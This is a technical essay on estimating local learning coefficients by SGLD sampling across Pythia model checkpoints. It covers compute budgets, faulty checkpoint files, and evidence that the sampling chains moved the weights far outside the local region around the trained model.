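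Sampling noise makes neighbouring checkpoints hard to compare even without thinning. Suppose a coefficient rises steadily from 1 to 2 over 100 checkpoints, and each estimate has an independent error of 0.05. The overall rise is obvious, but neighbouring checkpoints differ by only 0.01, and the error of that difference is 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. Reducing this error to 0.01 would take about 50 times as many independent draws and tokens. Between checkpoints six apart, the change is 0.06 and the error is the same, so thinning the series makes each change easier to detect but gives a less precise estimate of when it happened.

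Using the same strings and random perturbations at every checkpoint, as Ji and colleagues did in their curvature measurements, can reduce the noise in the difference between checkpoints without extra compute. If the errors at neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.98, the error of the difference in the example falls from 0.07 to 0.01. This helps less with long SGLD chains, because even chains with the same noise gradually separate when their gradients differ.

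Differences between neighbouring checkpoints are also sensitive to faulty files. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, report that the public checkpoint of Pythia-1B at step 116,000 contains the wrong weights, apparently from another training run. Because the checkpoints on either side of it are close to each other, a full sweep that includes the faulty file gives each component one wrong value and two wrong changes in opposite directions. The LLC and the ablation effect could both jump in the same two intervals, which would make them seem more closely related. Among about 150 intervals, these two could raise a rank correlation between the changes by up to 0.04.

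*Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports a different fault in Pythia-2.8B, where files with different labels had identical contents. The paper recommends computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for every checkpoint before starting. Measuring the distance between successive checkpoints would have caught the fault in Pythia-1B, which hashes would have missed because the faulty weights were unlike any others in the series. This measurement takes very little compute compared with sampling.

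### Panels, layers and groups of heads

The 33 components that Ji and colleagues measured most closely were the 26 in their bracket-matching circuit and seven others chosen at random. Measuring only a set like this takes 23% of the computation of a full sweep. It works well for questions about the circuit, which the researchers had identified through interventions without using the geometry.

The panel does not represent the rest of the network well. The researchers used the measured curvatures to calculate the quadratic estimate at a very high nβ, where it comes closer to a count of constrained directions. The correlation between changes in this count and changes in ablation effect was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Studying the circuit alone would have suggested that the count is almost unrelated to ablation effect. Seven random controls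 are also too few to find rare cases. If one in ten of the other components behaved unusually, there would be a 48% chance that the seven included none of them.

Another option is to sample several components together. In the SGLD sweep of Pythia-1B, sampling all 16 layers took one-eighth as much compute as sampling every component individually.

On a quadratic loss, a joint estimate sets limits on the separate ones. Let H be the curvature matrix of a group with d weights, and let A = (nβ/γ)·H. Summed over all directions, the formula from the first section becomes

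joint estimate = ½ · tr[ A(I + A)⁻¹ ] = ½ · ( d − tr[ (I + A)⁻¹ ] )

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix (I + A)⁻¹ is γ times the covariance of the sampled weights, so the estimate is lower when the weights have more room to vary. Freezing the other components cannot give component j more room. In matrix terms, the block of (I + A)⁻¹ that belongs to j is at least as large as (I + Aⱼⱼ)⁻¹, where Aⱼⱼ is the block of A for j alone. Adding up the traces over all components gives

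joint estimate ≤ sum of the separate estimates

The two are equal only if no curvature terms link the components. The joint estimate is also at least as high as the estimate for any single component, because each eigenvalue of Aⱼⱼ is at most the corresponding eigenvalue of A. So if the loss is quadratic and all runs use the same settings, a low joint estimate for a layer's eight heads means that each head's estimate is also low.

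For the toy loss (u+v)², the gap between the joint estimate and the sum of the separate estimates depends on nβ. With nβ/γ = 1, the separate estimates are 1/3 each and the joint estimate is 0.4, well below their sum of 0.67. With nβ/γ = 0.01, the sum is 0.0196 and the joint estimate is 0.0192, a difference of 2%. The gap is smaller because at low nβ/γ the estimate is close to a sum of curvatures, and the curvatures of separate components add up.

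Ji and colleagues compared a joint estimate for the eight heads in layer 0 with the sum of their separate estimates. On synthetic brackets at the final checkpoint, the joint estimate was 3.90 and the sum was 4.14, a difference of 5.8%, or 5.7 times a cautious standard error. At two earlier checkpoints the joint estimate was about 2% below the sum, which could be chance, and on natural text the difference was always below 1%. At the settings used, estimates are nearly sums of curvatures, so the heads may overlap much more than 5.8% in the directions that the data constrain.

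The small difference does not mean that the heads work independently. At step 32,000, removing all eight reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80 logits. The reductions from removing them one at a time summed to only 0.08, because the remaining heads could compensate for the missing one.

When the loss is not quadratic, a joint estimate can be higher than the sum of the separate estimates. Ji and colleagues give the example f(a,b) = a + b − ab, with trained values a = b = 1. If either weight stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the other does, so both restricted LLCs are zero. If both can move, the squared error is u²v², where u and v are their displacements, and the joint LLC is 1/2. A sweep of single components would miss this pair, which a run that varied both weights would find. This is a reason to include some layers or groups even when there is enough compute for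 every component.

### Screening before sampling

These reductions work best together, using a method that takes little compute to measure many cells and then running long chains on a few. For Pythia-1B, the first stage could cover all 144 components at 28 checkpoints, or 4,032 cells. It would randomly displace each component 20 times by a small fraction of its weights and compute the average KL divergence on 128 strings. For small displacements, this average is proportional to the Fisher trace. The method processes 327,680 tokens per cell, as many as the SGLD sweep, but needs no gradients. By the sweep formula, the whole stage would take about 0.15% of training compute, or 7 GPU-hours at the training speed assumed earlier.

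On a quadratic loss, the sum of curvatures used in such a screen gives an upper limit for the estimate. Each direction contributes ½·x/(1 + x), where x = nβμ/γ, and this is never more than ½·x. A component with a very low sum therefore cannot have a high estimate, but one with a high sum may still have a low estimate if most of the sum comes from a few steep directions. The limit becomes less useful as nβ grows, because x can then be far above 1.

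The second stage might sample 33 components at 12 checkpoints each, or 396 cells. Suppose each receives four chains of 2,000 steps with 32 strings of 128 tokens per batch:

4 × 2,000 × 32 × 128 ≈ 32.8 million tokens per cell

396 × 32.8 million ≈ 13.0 billion tokens, or 4.3% of training compute

This would take about 209 GPU-hours, so both stages together would take 216. Running the same chains on all 22,176 cells would take about 11,700 GPU-hours, or 2.4 times the training compute. Freezing would lower both figures. The chains would still have to pass their convergence checks, and some cells would probably need more steps.

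The 12 checkpoints can differ between components. If the screen shows a large change between two checkpoints 6,000 steps apart, repeatedly measuring the middle of the remaining interval locates the change to within 1,000 steps using at most three more checkpoints. This works only if the coefficient moves in one direction across the gap and the chains are precise enough to detect the change.

Some of the 33 components should be a random sample of those the screen rejected, run with long chains at the same settings. Otherwise there is no way to tell how many important components the screen missed. Ten would be reasonable, but if none of the ten had a high coefficient, up to about a quarter of the rejected components could still have one, at the 95% confidence level.

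## What sampling at Pythia scale has shown

Two studies have run learning-coefficient samplers on Pythia models with at least a billion weights. Urdshals and colleagues estimated LLCs for whole networks and found that the estimates correlated with an independent measure of complexity. Ji and colleagues estimated a restricted LLC for every component of Pythia-1B. When they checked how far their chains had moved the weights, they found that the sampled networks no longer made the same predictions as the trained model.

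### Whole networks up to 6.9 billion weights

Urdshals and colleagues studied nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared unstable. They sampled with a preconditioned form of SGLD that, like the RMSProp variant described earlier, gives each weight its own step size. The table compares their settings for models of a billion weights or more with those used to sample the whole network in the Pythia-1B sweep.

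| Setting | Whole-network study | Pythia-1B sweep, whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Text | the Pile | nested brackets |
| Sampler | preconditioned SGLD | plain SGLD |
| Chains × steps | 4 × 100 | 2 × 210 |
| Strings per step × tokens per string | 32 × 2,048 | 8 × 128 |
| Tokens per estimate | 26.2 million | 430,080 |
| nβ | 30 | 1.77 |
| γ | 300 | 0.1 |

One estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU, at roughly 2,100 tokens per second. Biderman and colleagues trained the same model at about 2,500 tokens per second per A100, according to their figures. The H200 is considerably faster than the A100, so the earlier GPU-hour estimates, which assume that sampling runs at training speed, are probably too low for large models.

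At this rate, estimating the LLC of the whole network at all 154 checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours. Giving each of the model's 162,624 cells the same budget as one whole-network estimate would take about 570,000 GPU-hours, or a little over 200,000 if the program skipped unnecessary work on the frozen weights.

The researchers had no true LLCs to compare with, so they tested their estimates against compression. Suppose a program rounds every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values. If the region of low-loss settings around the trained weights is small, the spacing has to be fine, and each weight takes more bits to store. Setting the volume of one grid cell equal to the volume of the low-loss region gives

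bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights and ε is the largest acceptable rise in loss. A network with a larger LLC should therefore need more bits. For each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a wide range of checkpoints in each model, the relation between this grid and the LLC estimate was close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98.

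This is the best evidence so far that sampling measures something real in networks of this size, but it is weaker than the R² suggests. The LLC estimates and the required precision both rise steadily during training, and any two such curves easily produce a good linear fit. The researchers also left some checkpoints out of the fits. The formula describes very small tolerances. At ε = 0.5, its leading term is λ/d, which cannot exceed half a bit per weight, so the theory predicts the direction of the relationship but not the slope they measured.

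Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with larger LLCs mostly tolerated less compression, but the relationship levelled off late in the training of Pythia-6.9B. Removing random attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

Networks with larger LLC estimates generally tolerated less random noise in their weights when the noise was proportional to each weight, but there was no simple pattern when every weight received noise of the same size. This suggests that the estimates measured more than sensitivity to equal noise on all weights, although preconditioning also makes the sampler's noise uneven across weights.

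Urdshals and colleagues are cautious about the values of their estimates, which change with the inverse temperature although in principle they should not. Watanabe's original choice of β = 1/log n did not give stable estimates. The step size also ranged from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, so comparisons between checkpoints of one model are more reliable than comparisons between models.

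### Susceptibilities

Ji and colleagues also point to related work on susceptibilities, including an application by Wang, Donoway and Murfet to a reward model (a network that scores another model's answers) with 9 billion weights. A susceptibility measures how an average over the sampled weights would respond to a slight change in the text. Suppose the change turns the loss L into L + h·ΔL, where h is small. Differentiating the average of a quantity φ with respect to h, at h = 0, gives

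rate of change = −nβ · Cov(φ, ΔL)

where the covariance is over the sampled weights. If the sampler moves only one head's weights, this describes how that head responds to the change in text.

A susceptibility can be computed from the same draws as a restricted LLC, but the LLC estimate depends on how much the loss rises on average, while a susceptibility depends on which quantities rise and fall together. Estimating one successfully is therefore only indirect evidence that the other can be estimated. Both describe the region around the trained weights only if the draws stay in that region.

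### The sweep of Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues ran the sampler on all 144 components, all 16 layers and the whole network, at all 154 checkpoints and on two versions of the bracket task:

2 × 154 × (144 + 16 + 1) = 49,588 estimates

One version has two types of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and the other has four types nested up to 16 deep. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack of the open brackets, so the researchers knew the correct value of every intermediate quantity, such as the current depth, at every position. This helped them find the circuit described earlier.

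Pythia-1B is only moderately good at the task. At the end of training, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions with four bracket types. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal there. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

All runs used nβ = 1.77, and the table below gives the other settings. Its last column is √(ε × updates), the typical distance the noise alone would move each weight by the end of a chain.

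| Weights sampled | ε | γ | Updates per chain | Movement from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | 160 | 0.063 |
| One MLP | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.025 | 160 | 0.049 |
| One layer | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.050 | 180 | 0.042 |
| Whole network | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.100 | 210 | 0.032 |

Every run produced a finite number, so a complete sweep of a billion-parameter model is feasible. Ji and colleagues don't report the running time or the hardware, so the earlier estimate of 265 GPU-hours for all of these runs remains unconfirmed.

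The last column suggests a problem, because a typical weight in Pythia-1B has a magnitude of about 0.024 and the noise in every row moves the weights by more than that.

### The locality region

To judge whether a displacement is small enough, Ji and colleagues defined a locality region in terms of the network's predictions. A displacement is inside the region if it meets four conditions:

- The average KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions is at most 0.02 nats.
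- The loss on the observed tokens changes by at most 0.1 nats.
- Accuracy changes by at most two percentage points.
- No weight matrix or bias vector moves by more than half its root-mean-square (RMS) size.

The first three conditions must hold both at the scored closing brackets and over all positions in the text. They must also hold at half and at a quarter of the displacement, which catches some cases where the predictions change along the way and then change back.

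Random displacements, 256 in each of 5,082 cells, give an idea of the region's size. When each weight moved by about 5% of the RMS size of its matrix, all 256 stayed inside the region in 98.3% of the cells. That share fell to 88.5% when the weights moved by 10%, and to 18% at 40%.

The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but any such region limits what the estimator can report. If all draws have a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats, and the estimator uses that divergence as its loss, then

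estimate ≤ 0.02 · nβ

This limits the estimate to at most 0.035 at the sweep's nβ of 1.77 and 0.6 at nβ = 30. Correctly estimating a component's LLC of 100 inside the region would require an nβ of at least 5,000.

Forcing the chain to stay inside at a low nβ would not help. If the draws were spread evenly over all settings with a divergence below 0.02, the volume law would give an average divergence of

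0.02 · λ / (λ + 1)

The value is 0.0182 for λ = 10 and 0.0198 for λ = 100. Nearly all the draws lie close to the edge of the region, so two components with very different LLCs would get almost the same estimate.

### How far the chains moved

Ji and colleagues measured the movement for four heads, one MLP and the whole network at steps 0, 2,000, 32,000 and 143,000, running two chains for each of the 24 conditions. They compared the sweep's settings with those of the DevInterp library, which uses γ = 100 and nβ = n/log n, which is 636 for the 5,475 scored positions. They also tried nβ = 1,700, two step sizes, and one very large γ.

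The table gives medians over the 24 conditions, except in the last column, which gives the whole network's loss at the final checkpoint. The unperturbed network has a loss of 1.38 at that checkpoint.

| Settings | Displacement / RMS weight | Chains inside the region | KL divergence (nats) | Whole-network loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep settings | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 | 10.56 |
| Library, ε = 10⁻⁵, nβ = 636 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
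| Library, ε = 10⁻⁵, nβ = 1,700 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Library, ε = 10⁻⁴, nβ = 636 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| Library, ε = 10⁻⁴, nβ = 1,700 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.53 | 7.24 |
| Strong pull, ε = 10⁻⁷, γ = 10⁶ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

Under the sweep's settings, the sampling chain moved the weights by almost five times their typical size and destroyed nearly everything the network had learned. The whole network's loss rose to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.83 nats of a model that assigns the same probability to every word in the vocabulary.

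Sampling single components did less damage, but no chain ended inside the region under the sweep or library settings. The median divergences are 78 to 176 times the limit of 0.02, so the result hardly depends on the choice of limit.

The six sets of weights are a small sample of the network, but noise causes nearly all the movement, and its size can be calculated for every cell. Ji and colleagues calculated a median displacement of 2.59 times the RMS weight across all components and checkpoints. The median in the test was higher, probably because half of its conditions came from steps 0 and 2,000, when the weights were smaller.

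The library runs confirm that noise and the pull explain the movement. With a = 1 − εγ/2, these two terms alone give each weight a variance after s updates of

ε · (1 − a^(2s)) / (1 − a²)

For γ = 100 and 160 updates, the formula predicts that raising ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ increases the displacement by a factor of 2.33. The measured factor was 6.88/2.96, or 2.32. Changing nβ made no visible difference.

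### Negative estimates

With the library settings, 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions gave negative estimates, depending on the step size and nβ. At the smaller step size, the median estimates were −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700. Dividing these medians by nβ gives a drop in average loss of about 0.3 nats.

The chains had in effect trained the network on the bracket strings. The loss counts only positions where a closing bracket comes next, so the network can probably reduce it by predicting fewer opening brackets. The KL divergence shows that the network's predictions changed a great deal while this loss fell.

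The gradient could do this even though its median size, at nβ = 1,700 and the smaller step size, was only about 0.0014 of the noise. The noise is spread over all of a head's roughly 2.1 million weights, so its size along any one direction is about 1/1,450 of its total size. The gradient points in one direction, and along that direction it is about twice as large as the noise. It also points in a similar direction from step to step, whereas the noise partly cancels out.

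The negative values are partly due to the choice of loss. Using the KL divergence would have prevented them, but the weights would still have moved too far, because the noise caused most of the displacement.

### Why a stronger pull does not solve the problem

The obvious remedy is to increase γ. If the pull acts alone for long enough, each weight settles into a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/√γ. At γ = 100 the standard deviation is 0.1, about four times a typical weight, so longer chains would have moved even further from the trained weights. At the sweep's γ of 0.012 it is about 9, nearly 400 times a typical weight, and the chains stayed as close as they did only because they were short.

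To hold the weights within 5% of their typical size, the standard deviation has to be about 0.0012, which requires

γ = 1 / 0.0012² ≈ 7 × 10⁵

Such a chain settles quickly and stays inside the region, but the data have almost no influence on where it goes. In each direction, the data's influence relative to the pull is nβμ/γ, where μ is the curvature and γ is the strength of the pull. The curvatures of a typical head at the final checkpoint sum to roughly 170 in the original weights. Even if all of that curvature lay in a single direction, nβμ at nβ = 636 would be about 110,000, well below the γ of 700,000. The curvature is actually spread over many directions, and the pull dominates in each of them.

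The draws are then practically the same as Gaussian noise around the trained weights. This Gaussian is the prior in the sampled distribution, which is why Ji and colleagues write that only the prior remains. The loss at the draws is still informative because it rises more for a component with more curvature. At nβ = 636, the estimate for the typical head would be about 0.08, which is half its summed curvature times nβ/γ. But adding Gaussian noise directly and running the network forward could give the same number without a chain or gradients.

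With a pull this strong, nβ must also be larger for the data to affect the distribution noticeably. Curvature measurements suggest that this effect begins around nβ = 40,000 at this radius. The Metropolis chains described earlier began to fail not far above that value. There may be a usable range in between, but an ordinary SGLD sweep with a better choice of γ would not reach it. Ji and colleagues conclude that researchers have to restrict the draws to the local region directly, because tuning the chain will not keep them there.

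### What the estimates still followed

The sweep's estimates were far from random, even though they did not describe the immediate neighbourhood of the trained weights. The main evidence is the comparison, described earlier, with a linear probe that recovers the distance to the latest unmatched opening bracket.

For each component, Ji and colleagues correlated various measurements with the probe's accuracy over the 154 checkpoints. The table gives the median correlation across the 144 components, except for the network's loss, which is a single series.

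| Measurement | Over training | After removing the time trend | Changes between neighbouring checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD estimate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Squared size of the gradient | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Effect of ablation | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Loss of the unperturbed network | −0.37 | 0.11 | −0.12 |

The SGLD estimates tracked the probe much more closely than the alternatives did, and the association remained after the researchers removed the overall trend. The last column is near zero for all four measurements, so none of them helps date a particular change.

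Some of the association between the SGLD estimates and the probe comes from weight size. The sampler adds noise of the same absolute size to all heads, so it disturbs heads with small weights more. After removing the time trend, the inverse of a component's RMS weight correlated with the probe at 0.51 on its own. When Ji and colleagues also controlled for the network's loss and weight size, the association of the SGLD estimates fell from 0.60 to 0.46. For the version with two bracket types, it fell to 0.24.

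The entire network also has only one probe curve, so the comparison cannot show that an estimate identifies the component responsible for a change. A more specific test removed each of 27 early components in turn and refitted the probe to measure how much information about the distance was lost. At the final checkpoint, the amount lost correlated at 0.59 with the SGLD estimates and at 0.45 with ordinary ablation effects. Over 12 checkpoints, the median correlations were 0.25 and 0.28, respectively. The SGLD estimates therefore contained some information about individual components but had no clear advantage over ablation.

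The results are more encouraging for the eight heads in layer 0, which were all among the 23 components with the highest SGLD estimates at the end of training. Removing all eight halved the network's preference for the correct bracket, from 3.56 to 1.78 logits. Earlier in training, these heads could compensate for one another, so a method that finds such groups without testing every combination would be useful. However, changes to layer 0 may raise the loss more simply because every later layer depends on it.

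The SGLD estimates for these heads also changed late in training, while removing individual heads came to have a larger effect. The effects of removing them one at a time summed to 0.08 logits at step 32,000 and 1.33 at the final checkpoint, close to the 1.56 from removing them together in the same series. Researchers hope learning coefficients will reveal this kind of reorganization, but this is a single example.

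Comparing the SGLD estimates with a count of constrained directions is a more direct check, because that count is much closer to what an LLC should measure. Ji and colleagues calculated the count from the curvatures. Within each component, after controlling for the Fisher trace, the network's loss, weight size and training step, the count and the SGLD estimate had a median correlation of 0.37 over training. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, it was 0.10.

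The estimates correlated more strongly (0.50) with how much faster the loss rises than a quadratic approximation predicts. This is plausible for chains that go far beyond the quadratic region, but most components share the same trend in this quantity, so it is a poor guide to individual components' behavior.

### The whole-network curve and the training loss

The rise in the whole-network estimates during training had a simpler explanation. Each estimate depends on the mean loss over the draws minus the loss at w*. If the chain destroys the network's performance at every checkpoint, the mean loss over the draws stays about the same, and the estimate rises because the loss at w* falls.

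Ji and colleagues found nearly this pattern. The whole-network estimates correlated with the negative of the unperturbed loss at 0.989 for two bracket types and 0.991 for four. A fit with a constant loss for the sampled networks explained 86% of the variation for two types and 92% for four. The constants were 9.0 and 9.8 nats, not far below the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing.

After step 2,000, when the unperturbed loss changed less, the same fit explained only 18% and 49%, so the later part of the curve contains other information. This explanation also does not fully account for the single-component results, because controlling for the loss and the time trend left their association with the probe almost unchanged.

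Any published estimate can be checked by dividing it by nβ, which gives the average rise in loss. With nβ = 30, as in the whole-network study, an estimate of 30 means that the sampled networks were worse by 1 nat on average, twice the rise that Urdshals and colleagues allowed when they tested compression. If sampling reduced a network with an ordinary loss of about 2.5 nats to uniform guessing, the estimate at this nβ would be about 250, whatever the network's true LLC.

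### How far the problem extends

The displacement test comes from a recent preprint on one model and one artificial task. The chains were short, and the sampler did not use preconditioning. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that preconditioning makes estimates more reliable, and a better-designed sampler would almost certainly perform better in some respects.

Preconditioning, however, changes how quickly a chain explores but not the distribution it is meant to sample. With γ = 300, the value Urdshals and colleagues used, a settled chain would move each weight by about 0.058 along flat directions, still more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. Their chains may not have moved that far in 100 steps, in which case the estimates depend on the step size and chain length. The estimates' close relationship with compression suggests that they are informative anyway.

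The small dataset also weakened the data's influence. In Watanabe's theory, nβ grows with the number of data points. For all 300 billion training tokens of Pythia-1B, n/log n is about 11 billion, compared with 636 for the bracket task. At that value the data would confine the weights much more tightly, but current methods could not sample the distribution, because the difference between steep and flat directions would be far greater than in the Metropolis runs that already failed. The problem is that practical samplers use values of nβ at which the noise carries them away from the trained weights, not that the theory is wrong.

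The findings also do not overturn the results from small transformers. Wang and colleagues used γ = 200, which allows movements of about 0.07 per weight. Whether that is too much depends on the size of the weights in their network. A poor estimate of an LLC can still be useful for sorting components if someone has checked it against independent evidence, as Wang and colleagues did with ablation. Their check covered the 16 heads in their own network, so it does not validate the measurement for Pythia-1B.

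Researchers can test for displacement before sweeping all components. Repeating the 24 conditions under one set of settings takes about 8 million tokens, or 0.1% of the full sweep, and measuring displacement only requires subtracting the trained weights from the final ones.

Another useful control replaces each chain with Gaussian noise of the same size. In the earlier whole-network control, removing the gradient changed the average rise in loss by only about 11%. If the ranking of single components stayed the same without the gradient, the chains would add nothing to that ranking. Noise needs only forward passes, so testing all 144 components at one checkpoint would take about 15 minutes on one GPU at the training speed assumed earlier.
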